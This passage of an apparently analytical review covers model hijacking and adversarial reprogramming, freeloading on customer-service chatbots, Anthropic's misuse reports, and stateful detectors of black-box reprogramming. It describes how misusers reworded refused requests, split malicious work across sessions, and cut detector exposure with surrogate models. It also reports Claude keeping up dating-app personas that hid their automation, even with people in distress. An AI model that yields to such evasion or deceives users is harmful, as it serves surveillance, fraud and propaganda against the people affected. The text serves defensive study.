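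That is far fewer pictures than in 2021, but here the attacker supplies the entire synthetic dataset. The owner also has to accept a weak model. In several tests, the hijacked models classified the CIFAR-10 photographs with 64% to 68% accuracy, while the same type of network reached 88% in He and colleagues' experiments after training on the full collection. Mixing in real photographs sharply weakened the attack only when they made up more than 70% of the data.

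### Accountability risk

Salem and colleagues saw two dangers in hijacking. One is the theft of computing power, but this saves the attacker little. They put the price of hosting a model at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, and the attacker still has to train and run the Camouflager.

The other is accountability risk, the danger that others will blame a model's owner for an illegal or unethical service they never meant to offer. In their examples, an attacker turns a harmless image classifier into a tool that recognises faces in pornographic films, or one that guesses people's sexuality from their features. Zhang and colleagues call this the main threat of hijacking. They argue that the hidden task doesn't have to work well, because one successful example might be enough to accuse the owner.

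That argument makes low accuracy less reassuring, but it omits the difficulty of proving the charge. A hijacked classifier still returns only the owner's labels, so the answer "frog" reveals nothing about anyone's sexuality until someone applies the attacker's private table. An accuser would have to produce the disguised pictures and the table, which are also evidence of tampering. The owner's reputation could still suffer, whatever a court would decide about responsibility. All of these training-time results come from benchmark datasets, and the papers describe only hypothetical cases in which an owner might be blamed.

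### SnatchML: a second answer from the same scores

*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi et al., 2024) showed that an attacker may not need to interfere with a model's training. A classifier's scores can carry information about the input that its top label leaves out. The attacker needs at least one labelled example for each answer in the new task. They run these examples through the model, store the scores, and then give each new input the label of the example with the closest scores.

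Suppose a model scores faces for anger, happiness and surprise, and an attacker has one photograph each of Ana, Ben and Carla. The scores in this example are invented.

| Photograph | Anger | Happiness | Surprise | Distance from the new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Ben | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.60 |
| Carla | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.96 |
| New photograph | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | |

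The distance from Ana is √((2.5 − 2.0)² + (4.5 − 5.0)² + (1.5 − 1.0)²) = √0.75, or about 0.87. This is the smallest of the three distances, so the attacker concludes that the new photograph shows Ana. The model labels the photograph "happiness", which would fit Carla just as well, so the attacker needs the scores and not just the label. The attack can also easily fail, since an angry photograph of Ana might have scores closer to Ben's.

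An attacker with white-box access can compare internal features instead of final scores, which usually works better because the features contain more detail. Either way, the attacker doesn't change the input or the model. There can be more possible answers than labels, and the same outputs can serve several hidden tasks at once.

### What the outputs gave away

Ghorbel and colleagues trained four types of network to recognise emotions, then used them to identify people in the Olivetti collection, a set of 400 photographs of 40 people. They report that two of the four ranked the right person first in over 60% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Another table in the paper gives lower figures for what appears to be the same test on those two networks: 56% and 48% from internal features, and 32% and 23% from scores, the lowest of which is still about nine times chance. In that table, MobileNet,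 a more compact network, scored only 7% to 8%.

A second experiment used faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The last column gives the accuracy of models the researchers openly trained on both tasks.

| The model's own task | What the attacker inferred | From scores | From internal features | Random guessing | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Ethnicity (5 groups) | 32–38% | 35–42% | 20% | 70–76% |
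| Age | Gender | 55–61% | 57–63% | 50% | 85–88% |
| Gender | Age (6 groups) | 29–36% | 35–45% | 17% | 64–67% |

Gender was hard to infer. Ethnicity inference was up to twice as accurate as random guessing, but random guessing is a weak standard when the groups differ in size. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) used the same collection of faces and found that always guessing the largest group would be right 42.5% of the time. If SnatchML's test photographs had a similar mix, none of its age models beat that rule. SnatchML's accuracy figures alone don't show that an age model reveals much about ethnicity.

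Song and Shmatikov's own attack is better evidence for the privacy concern. They trained a small network to predict ethnicity from the internal features of a gender classifier, and it was right 62.2% of the time, almost 20 percentage points above the simple rule. It did nearly as well when the gender classifier was trained on faces of only one race. On another dataset, the attack identified individuals from a gender classifier's features with 33.7% accuracy, against 1.4% for the simple rule. However, this attack needs many labelled examples, while SnatchML can work with one per person.

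Medical models also leaked information. A model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays let the attacker tell viral from bacterial infections with 76% to 79% accuracy on the best network. A model for irregular heartbeats let the attacker identify which of 90 people a heart trace came from in about 30% of cases. Patients who agree to a heart test probably don't expect the result to identify them.

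All of these results come from the laboratory. Ghorbel and colleagues say they tested models "deployed on AWS", Amazon's cloud service, but they used only their own models and attacked no public or commercial service. The face collections are also small and uniform. The Olivetti photographs, for instance, all have a plain black background, unlike images from a street camera.

### Is spare capacity the reason?

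Ghorbel and colleagues' main explanation is that neural networks have more weights than their task requires, which lets them learn details the task doesn't need, such as whether someone wears glasses. If so, larger networks should leak more.

To test this, they varied the width of their emotion models from a quarter of the normal size to two and a half times. Identification generally improved with size, but not by much. One network gained about 13% by the time it was 1.25 times its normal width and then levelled off. MobileNet gained at most 6%. ResNet-9 gained 2% on one collection of faces and 9% on the other. (The researchers also built two defences on related ideas, compressing the model and training it to unlearn a named task.)

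Other results in the same paper fit this explanation poorly. A network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, with no emotion training, identified people in the Olivetti collection with 87% to 91% accuracy, well above the accuracy of the emotion models. On the collection used for emotion training, a network with random weights identified people with 47% accuracy from its scores and 67% from its features, while the best emotion model reached a little over 40%. The random network's accuracy can't be the result of learning too much, because that network was never trained.

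For tasks unrelated to the original one, Ghorbel and colleagues offer a second explanation that fits these results better. Even a random network tends to keep similar inputs close together and different inputs apart. Two photographs of Ana are already alike as pictures, so their outputs are alike too, and the nearest reference identifies her. If this is the main reason, emotion training may even make identification harder, because it teaches the network to ignore differences between people. The experiments compare SnatchML with random guessing and with models trained on both tasks, so they don't show how well an attacker would do by comparing the pictures directly, without a model.

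Zhang and colleagues also expected their attack to depend on spare capacity. They tried to hide a text task in a simple network that could sort photographs with only 53% accuracy, and the attack still worked well. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the variety of the training data matters more. In their experiments, a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50, and they take this as a sign that varied data lead a network to learn more general features. Spare capacity may contribute, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the main cause, and a smaller model won't necessarily reveal less.

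### When the owner is the misuser

In the scenarios so far, an outsider exploits the owner's model. Ghorbel and colleagues also consider an owner who deliberately misuses a legitimate model. In their example, a company or public authority buys an emotion-recognition model for its security cameras from a trusted vendor, then secretly uses the model's outputs on the same video to track members of a minority.

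Here the vendor is the provider and the camera owner is the deployer. The owner is entitled to send the video to the model, and the images contain no adversarial program or disguise that could raise suspicion. The model is unchanged since the vendor sold it, so the owner can show an inspector a certified product doing its approved job. If the model runs on the owner's equipment, the owner can also read its internal features, and the vendor may see nothing.

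The misuse happens after the model has produced its output, when the owner uses software to compare the features of passers-by with those of a set of reference photographs. An inspector who examined the whole system could find the software and the photographs, but testing the model alone would not reveal the misuse. *UniReFP* (November 2026) lets a vendor recognise its own image model after someone has adapted it to another task, provided that the new task involves the same categories of things. But with SnatchML the owner hasn't adapted the model, so recognising it would prove only that the owner has the product it bought.

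An owner who wanted to track people could install face-recognition software, which would be more accurate than SnatchML but harder to conceal. With the accuracy measured for ethnicity, a camera system using SnatchML would put most people in the wrong group. That might deter an owner who needs reliable results, but not one who is willing to harm people by stopping and questioning them in error.

Ghorbel and colleagues see a gap in rules such as the EU's AI Act that judge a system's risk by its task, because a model trained for a harmless task may also serve a harmful one. Song and Shmatikov made a similar point about data protection law in 2019. They argued that regulators should focus on how people use a model, since nobody can list everything it has learned. The camera example supports their argument, because the approved use and the forbidden one involve the same model, video and outputs.

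## How are language models repurposed, and for which forbidden uses?

To repurpose a classifier, an attacker has to search for an adversarial program, tamper with training data or compare the model's scores with those of reference examples. People mostly repurpose a language model by just asking it to do the new task. The instruction replaces the adversarial program, and the model answers in ordinary words, so users don't need a table to translate a label such as "ostrich" into an answer such as ten.

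### An instruction in place of a program

Someone who wants a chatbot to write fifty posts praising a politician can type the request in a minute, without seeing the weights or collecting examples, because a general language model can already do the task. They only have to get past whatever restricts the model's use. In the 2018 attack by Elsayed and colleagues, it took 20 million image passes to get a network to count squares, a task nobody had trained it to do.

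Some of those restrictions come from the provider, which trains the model to refuse certain requests. The deployer usually adds a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the customer's first message. A restaurant might use it to tell the model that it is the restaurant's assistant and should talk only about food. The customer's message is added as more text, and the model generates its answer from both. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight, but this is a learned tendency, and customers can sometimes get a model to ignore the system prompt.

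Nik Kale, a security specialist, calls the system prompt "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism" in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article in the trade magazine CIO. He adds that such a system checks the session but not the customer's intent. In the same article, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia blames the companies for installing a general-purpose model and labeling it customer service.

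### A restaurant chatbot that wrote code

The best-known example is Pepper, the chatbot of the American restaurant chain Chipotle. Pepper has taken orders since 2020, at first through Facebook Messenger. In March 2026 Nishant Hooda, who heads a company that sells chatbot-testing tools, posted an exchange in which Pepper appeared to answer programming questions, and the post spread widely. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported on March 24 that Chipotle had already blocked off-topic conversations with the bot.

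At first, people typed their questions into Chipotle's chat window. The developer Maksim Soltan then worked out how the window exchanged messages with the system behind it, so that other software could send messages the same way. Rob Dezendorf built this connection into OpenCode, a free programming tool, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Its users could ask for code at Chipotle's expense without visiting the company's website.

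Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product to stop outside tools from using the connection. By then, 824 people had bookmarked the project on the code-sharing site GitHub and dozens had copied it. The project page also invited developers to do the same with the chatbots of other large companies, including Home Depot and Sephora. Yafit Lev-Aritz, an associate professor of law, told Gizmodo that the real legal risk lay in this invitation. Chipotle's change did not protect the other companies, and it is a narrower fix than making its chatbot, Pepper, refuse programming questions.

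The accounts of this affair are hard to reconcile. In April Chipotle told CIO that someone had faked the original post with Photoshop, and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. Chipotle didn't answer follow-up questions. But on June 5 *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quoted the project page, which described Pepper as still live and powered by a system called Amelia. If Pepper couldn't write code, or if Chipotle had restricted it to discussing burritos in March, a programming tool built on it would have been useless in June, and Chipotle would have had less reason to cut the tool off. The developers' version seems more likely, but neither CIO nor Gizmodo reports that its own staff got code from Pepper.

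The evidence about Amazon is firmer. Customers got the company's chatbot to write a short program for the Fibonacci sequence and give a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO reproduced this. Older incidents embarrassed companies more than they gave users free labour. In December 2023 a man got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for one dollar, but the dealer declined to honour the deal. A month later, the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem criticising the company.

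### What freeloaders cost

Providers usually charge deployers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Kale estimates that a normal support conversation uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a programming question easily uses more than 2,000.

A small share of such conversations can therefore make up a large share of the bill. If 5 conversations in every 100 cost ten times the normal amount, the 95 ordinary ones cost 95 units and the other five cost 50, so those five account for about a third of the total. Gogia similarly estimates that 5% to 8% of traffic could account for a quarter or more of the spending.

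The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% is an assumption that nobody quoted in the article had measured. Justin St-Maurice, a technical adviser, doubts that many people would bother, since they could use a free ChatGPT account instead. Kale replies that free accounts have limits and support bots often have none. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner expects little financial damage, because most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run their own models. The opportunity does seem to be common. *Wild Chatbots*, a study of 20 chatbot plug-ins by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, identified thousands of websites that use plug-ins with serious vulnerabilities, though this count doesn't show how many people have exploited them.

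This kind of freeloading is theft of service, but the content is mostly harmless. The deployer pays the provider for the Fibonacci program or the recipe, and neither hurts anyone. St-Maurice worries more that a customer who has got code out of a support bot may wonder what else it will do. Someone who asked it for a phishing email would be using the deployer's account.

### How misusers phrase forbidden requests

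Most of what is publicly known about forbidden uses comes from the providers. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. The misusers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation case, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

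Some misusers did not disguise what they wanted. One person in rural Bangladesh, whom Anthropic doesn't identify, wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request political fabrications from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for pictures. The person rotated through 29 accounts and produced at least 300 false stories.

Other users presented their requests as legitimate work, or reworded them after the first attempt failed. Chinese security staff told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. When Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing dissent, the user reworded the request and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude score articles by a radio station's staff.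 Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, so the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and continued.

A third approach was to split the work. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer. Its safeguards were less effective when the developer broke the project into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development and spread them over several sessions.

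Misusers also stored their instructions to avoid repeating them. One operator, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, kept a file that gave Claude the same mission against the Muslim Brotherhood across hundreds of sessions. The file resembles the adversarial program of 2018, which was also a fixed addition to every input, except that anyone can read the file and see its purpose.

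### A phone-monitoring system for Mali

The surveillance case with the largest potential reach is Lakana 360, a system for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, a single Claude subscriber built it, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It also recognises the same voice on different SIM cards, flags people who use encryption and infers secret meetings.

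Claude's contribution was software engineering. It helped to design and write a system that would normally need a team, although Anthropic offers no estimate of how long the consultant would have taken without it. The finished platform writes intelligence files on people with a language model that runs on local computers. (One passage of Anthropic's account has the consultant directing Claude itself to generate these files, but the company states elsewhere that Claude's role was to design the software.)

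Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that compiles a file on any phone number the service enters. The platform also keeps this data indefinitely.

Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's work with Claude but didn't affect the platform. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the government "ultimately just deployed" the platform locally using other models. If Anthropic's description is right, the finished product never depended on Claude, so no ban could have switched it off, though the Axios wording could suggest that Mali switched models after losing access to Claude. As with the camera owner who runs SnatchML on its own equipment, the provider can no longer observe the system once the customer has installed it.

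How the service has used the platform is unknown. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but it doesn't connect Lakana 360 to any particular arrest.

The case also shows why code is hard to screen. A database of phone calls needs much the same programming whether a telephone company uses it for billing or a spy agency uses it to track dissidents. Two Iranian security units seem to have benefited from this similarity. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

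### Seventy news sites from one advertising agency

According to Anthropic, LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used one Claude account to help run about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each site had made-up journalists and a matching account on the social network X. More than 250 other accounts posted comments to make the sites look popular.

Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. The prompts specified the format, exact length and number of links so that the agency's software could publish the results automatically. Sometimes the agency had Claude slant one source story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

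Its politics changed from country to country, and Anthropic concludes that the agency was selling influence to clients, who remain unknown. The Congolese material mostly supported the country's government in its conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

The operation's sites revealed their connection in September 2025, when they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic banned the account and rated the operation's impact as two on a scale of one to six, meaning that the content had appeared on several platforms but hadn't spread beyond the network's own accounts. The company describes this as stopping the operation early. The ban did come before the content reached a wider audience, but the sites had already been publishing for some time. The agency had registered them in mid-2025,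 and if the ban fell in the period that Anthropic's report covers, it came in December 2025 at the earliest, more than eleven weeks after the identical articles.

Claude helped the agency produce more text, in languages its staff may not have spoken, but didn't bring it readers. Most of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report likewise drew little or no genuine interest, and the ones that reached the most people were backed by broadcasters. For instance, an employee of a Russian state media outlet that already had viewers used Claude to prepare captions and scripts for television, and at least some of that text went on air.

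The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had a radio station that broadcast the material every day, and Anthropic rated that operation's impact as four. In Kenya, one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. The posts never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, and Anthropic gave that campaign the lowest rating, one. Claude wrote the text in both cases, so the difference in reach probably came from the radio station.

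OpenAI has found the same kind of misuse. In August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT for posts supporting Russia and for a fake index of countries' "sovereignty" (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). The two companies also share leads. Anthropic began investigating the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI warned it about a banned user who had returned to ChatGPT.

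### Dating apps with invented partners

In the main fraud case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles that users saw were characters played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 of these characters and about 2.36 million messages from them. At least 25,000 people took part in the conversations.

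Users got a limited number of messages and matches and had to buy coins for more. The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a set series of stages. The other profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow, which could convince a doubtful customer. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies at a time to these workers, who tapped one.

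Claude played the assigned character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, and no single conversation showed that the customer had been promised a human or was paying by the message. The failure was worse in a few conversations, including some in which people disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, because Claude's reasoning identified the harm and it still stayed in character.

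Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. Anthropic doesn't say how much money customers lost. The method wasn't new, since Anthropic (2025) had already described a romance scam bot that other fraudsters used to write their messages. But the dating apps ran at a much larger scale and carried on most of the conversations without a human fraudster.

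### Cyberattacks, weapons, biology and distillation

The remaining four areas differ a good deal in what counts as misuse and in how strong the evidence is.

Among forbidden uses, models have taken over the most work in cyberattacks. State-linked spies, criminals and lone activists all used Claude, sometimes for advice and sometimes to carry out attacks with little supervision. The fastest attacks went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. People still chose most of the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. The attackers used familiar techniques, such as phishing and stolen passwords, but needed less labour to carry them out.

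In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use of AI, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), was to create offensive tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had done. Anthropic concludes that the ability to coordinate AI systems, rather than technical skill, now separates the more dangerous actors from the less dangerous ones. The percentage applies only to accounts already banned for cyber misuse, not to Claude's users or to misuse in general.

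In the six weapons cases, people in China, Russia and Yemen used Claude for software, procurement or collecting public information. Those developing weapons already had the relevant expertise and equipment, and used Claude for related programming and documents. Anthropic knows of one live test, which appears to have failed.

The five biology cases are harder to call misuse because they involve working scientists whose research could help make either medicines or weapons, and Anthropic expressly doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. In the two cases about toxins, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it offers no service. A separate check of 30 days of activity connected with hostile states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that such researchers want access to American models and will hide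 where they are to get it, but much weaker evidence that anyone is making a biological weapon with Claude.

Anthropic attributes illicit distillation of Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest campaign it reports was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to send nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The exchanges were often ordinary programming tasks, forbidden because they were sent from false accounts for the purpose of distillation. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, so there is reason for some caution.

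### How the 2018 forecasts have fared

Elsayed and colleagues made their forecasts when they had only image classifiers to go on. The published cases now allow a rough check.

| Forecast of 2018 | Verdict | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of computing power from public services | Seen | Free programming help from Amazon's chatbot; attacks run on other companies' stolen access to Claude |
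| Solving captchas to open spam accounts | Not found | Operators had fake accounts in large numbers, but no case here describes a model solving captchas |
| AI assistants turned into spies | Partly seen | Customers used Claude to profile dissidents and build surveillance systems |
| AI assistants turned into spam bots | Seen | Invented news, batches of fake grassroots posts, 2.36 million messages from dating characters |
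| Tasks that violate the provider's principles | Seen | Cases in all seven areas of Anthropic's report |

The verdict on captchas is the least certain, because solving them would be a minor step in a large operation, and a company that selects its most notable cases to report has little reason to mention it. Attackers certainly still open accounts in bulk, which was the purpose of the forecast attack. One commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, and the distillers used false identities and stolen cards to open thousands of accounts with Anthropic. It is not known whether a model helped any of them get past a captcha.

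Spying is rated only "partly seen" because the forecast most naturally describes an assistant that someone turns against its own user, since a spy usually has access to the victim's secrets. In Anthropic's surveillance cases, the customers were the spies, and they used Claude on data they had obtained by other means. Anthropic also lists prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that someone else's AI system will read, among the methods of opportunistic hackers. That is a more likely way to turn an assistant against its user. For spam, it makes little difference who owns the assistant, because the recipients suffer either way.

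The forecasts were much less accurate about method than about the general risk that people would use models for forbidden tasks. Elsayed and colleagues expected attackers to find adversarial programs, but in all of these cases people used plain instructions, sometimes with ordinary software around them.

### Why the cases can't show how common misuse is

A case appears in a provider's report only if the provider noticed it, investigated it and decided to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigations start from its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". The selection would therefore leave out ordinary misuse, such as a student getting a chatbot to write one threatening message, however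 often it happened.

The number of cases can also rise even if misuse doesn't, for example because a provider has hired more investigators or written a new rule. The reports don't give the figures needed to calculate a rate, such as how many accounts the investigators examined and how many forbidden requests went unnoticed.

Careless people are probably overrepresented among known cases. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Anthropic notes that in biology, open malice tends to be a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Someone who splits up the work well and never mentions its purpose is less likely to get caught, so the known cases may understate the skill of misusers as well as their number.

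Outsiders also can't check most of what Anthropic reports, because the conversations are private and the company attributes the operations largely on its own authority. Its reports on dangerous customers also advertise how capable the product is. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic publishes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without asking questions. That complaint is partly right, but it doesn't fit every case. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about the Central African Republic and had published its own findings on the radio station. Journalists had described one surveillance vendor's product in 2023, from a leaked brochure that closely matches what Anthropic saw. LKM's websites and X accounts were public. For Mali, Anthropic offers much less that an outsider could check.

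The largest gap in the evidence is misuse of models whose providers publish nothing about it, or that people run on their own computers. Axios reports that Anthropic has seen some actors move to openly available models after its safeguards hindered them. Anthropic's statistics don't include what these actors do after they switch.

Anthropic saw some of this hidden part by accident, through the distillation cases, when it found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was examining camera footage of a single person for abnormal behaviour and thought the model was Moonshot's. Engineers who believed they were using DeepSeek were building a police system that compared people's movements with their records. Anthropic would not have known about either use if Moonshot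 and DeepSeek had answered the requests with their own models.

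## Can a provider spot reprogramming in the pattern of queries?

A provider that inspects each picture customers send could notice adversarial reprogramming when the program is a visible frame of coloured noise around a small image, but attackers can hide it. In a 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of a handwritten digit, reduced the digit and the program to a small fraction of the normal range of pixel values, and added both to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The result still looked like that photograph, and the classifier could still identify the digits, though less accurately than with a visible program.

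However, they used the same photograph for every digit. Each picture looks harmless by itself, but a customer who sends thousands of near-copies of one photograph is behaving strangely. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier queries from the same account. It seems well suited to black-box reprogramming, because estimating a gradient through an interface takes many almost identical queries.

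*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the method against a different attack, which searches for a small change that makes a classifier mislabel a picture. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), who also developed the gradient-alignment theory, then tried it on reprogramming in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*. According to them, nobody had previously shown a defence that worked against black-box reprogramming.

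### How the detector works

The detector uses an encoder, a small neural network that turns each picture into 256 numbers. It treats these numbers as coordinates and measures the distance between any two pictures. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works badly because a slight shift or rotation changes nearly every pixel.

Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of ImageNet photographs. If d is the distance between the two pictures in a pair, the loss is ½d² when both belong to the same class and ½ × max(0, 1 − d)² when they don't. Training therefore pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes the others apart until the distance between them is at least 1.

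The detector handles each new query from an account as follows:

1. It encodes the picture.
2. If it has stored fewer than k earlier queries from the account, it stores the new one and waits for the next.
3. Otherwise, it finds the k stored queries nearest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold ρ, it flags the account. If not, it stores the query and carries on.

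The provider then blocks a flagged account, and the attacker has to open another. In the experiments, Zheng and colleagues simulated this by emptying the store after every detection.

The paper's example has ten queries, a to j, with k = 3. The detector stores a, b and c, then measures the distance from d to each of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The average is 0.3, so the detector flags the account and empties the store. Queries e, f and g refill it, and the detector can next test h. If it flags h too, only i and j are left, which is too few for a third detection. Ten queries can therefore produce at most two detections. If d had been far from the first three, the detector would have stored it and compared e with the nearest three of a, b, c and d.

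Each detection uses up at least k + 1 queries. With Q queries and D detections, Zheng and colleagues measure success by

σ* = D × (k + 1) ÷ Q

which is the share of the possible detections that the detector actually made.

For the real tests they set k to 50, following Chen and colleagues. A larger k allows a higher threshold at the same rate of false alarms, which forces an attacker to make the queries more different from one another. Chen and colleagues found that this benefit levelled off at around 50, while a smaller k allows an attack to be detected sooner and with less computation.

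### How many accounts an attacker needs

Zheng and colleagues reprogrammed two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, to grade diabetic eye disease and to distinguish seven types of skin lesion. They estimated each gradient from q random directions, which took q + 1 queries per image.

For eye disease on AlexNet, with q = 45, the attack used 2,400 × (45 + 1) = 110,400 queries by the paper's count. At one detection per 51 queries, the detector could make at most 2,164 detections. It made 1,810, or 83.6% of the maximum. If each detection closes an account, the attacker needs about 1,800 accounts to find one program, which was right 77.5% of the time. For skin lesions, the detector made 91% to 97% of the possible detections.

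The figure of 1,800 may be too low. The eye-disease test set has 2,400 images, but the paper describes an attacker who searches by going through 3,000 training images ten times. That would take 10 × 3,000 × 46 = 1.38 million queries and, at the same detection rate, about 22,600 accounts. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Smaller attacks would need far fewer accounts. With k = 50, the 10,230 queries that Tsai and colleagues sent to Microsoft's service could trigger at most 200 detections.

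The detector also can't judge an account before its 51st query, so it can force an attacker to use at most about one account for every 50 queries. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a rival detector, criticises Chen and colleagues' method for catching only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which leaves it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts.

Needing 1,800 accounts would probably stop a lone attacker who wanted a cheap image classifier, but it might not stop a large organization. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 at the same time.

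### Preparing the program on another model

An attacker can save queries by first finding a program on a surrogate model and then refining it with a few queries to the target. Zheng and colleagues tested this with ResNet50 as the surrogate for AlexNet and vice versa. The table compares their smallest direct searches with their smallest refinements.

| Task and target | Method | Queries | Detections | Share of maximum | Accuracy of the program |
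|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, AlexNet | Direct search | 110,400 | 1,810 | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| Eye disease, AlexNet | Surrogate first | 14,400 | 208 | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| Eye disease, ResNet50 | Direct search | 110,400 | 1,794 | 82.9% | 76.6% |
| Eye disease, ResNet50 | Surrogate first | 14,400 | 193 | 68.4% | 77.6% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | Direct search | 43,680 | 805 | 94.0% | 79.4% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | Surrogate first | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0% | 78.7% |
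| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | Direct search | 43,680 | 779 | 91.0% | 77.5% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | Surrogate first | 4,680 | 73 | 79.6% | 75.9% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the defence is weaker here but still effective. That is fair judged by the share of possible detections, which fell by 9 to 15 percentage points. But the attacker's cost depends on the number of accounts needed, which fell by about nine tenths. For skin lesions on AlexNet, it fell from 805 to 78, while the program lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. For eye disease, the programs that started on a surrogate were more accurate.

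These surrogates were unusually good because both networks had learned from the same ImageNet photographs. An attacker targeting a private commercial model may have to use a worse surrogate and make more queries for refinement.

However, the paper doesn't report how well a program from the surrogate works on the target before any refinement. If it works well enough, the attacker can skip the search on the target. Chen and colleagues state that their method can't detect attacks prepared entirely offline. The surrogate method that Zhang, Cai and colleagues published in 2026 should also be hard to catch this way, because it doesn't send the service near-identical queries.

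### What the experiments leave open

Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector and adapts to it, which they call the main limitation of their work. Chen and colleagues had run that test for the original attack. Their most effective disguise still triggered an average of 97 detections per successful attack, compared with 12 when the detector measured distances between raw pixels instead of using an encoder. But two later papers, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), report that attackers who adapt their queries can get past detectors that rely on similarity alone.

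Zheng and colleagues trained the encoders in the reprogramming study to judge whether two photographs belonged to the same class, but the encoders were right only 63% to 64% of the time. This low accuracy probably matters less than it seems when an attacker takes no precautions. Even a mediocre encoder should produce nearly the same 256 numbers for two pictures that differ by a tiny change, and the high detection rates suggest that these encoders did. The low accuracy could matter more when an attacker disguises the queries. Chen and colleagues trained their encoder to match altered copies of the same picture, which is closer to what the detector has to do.

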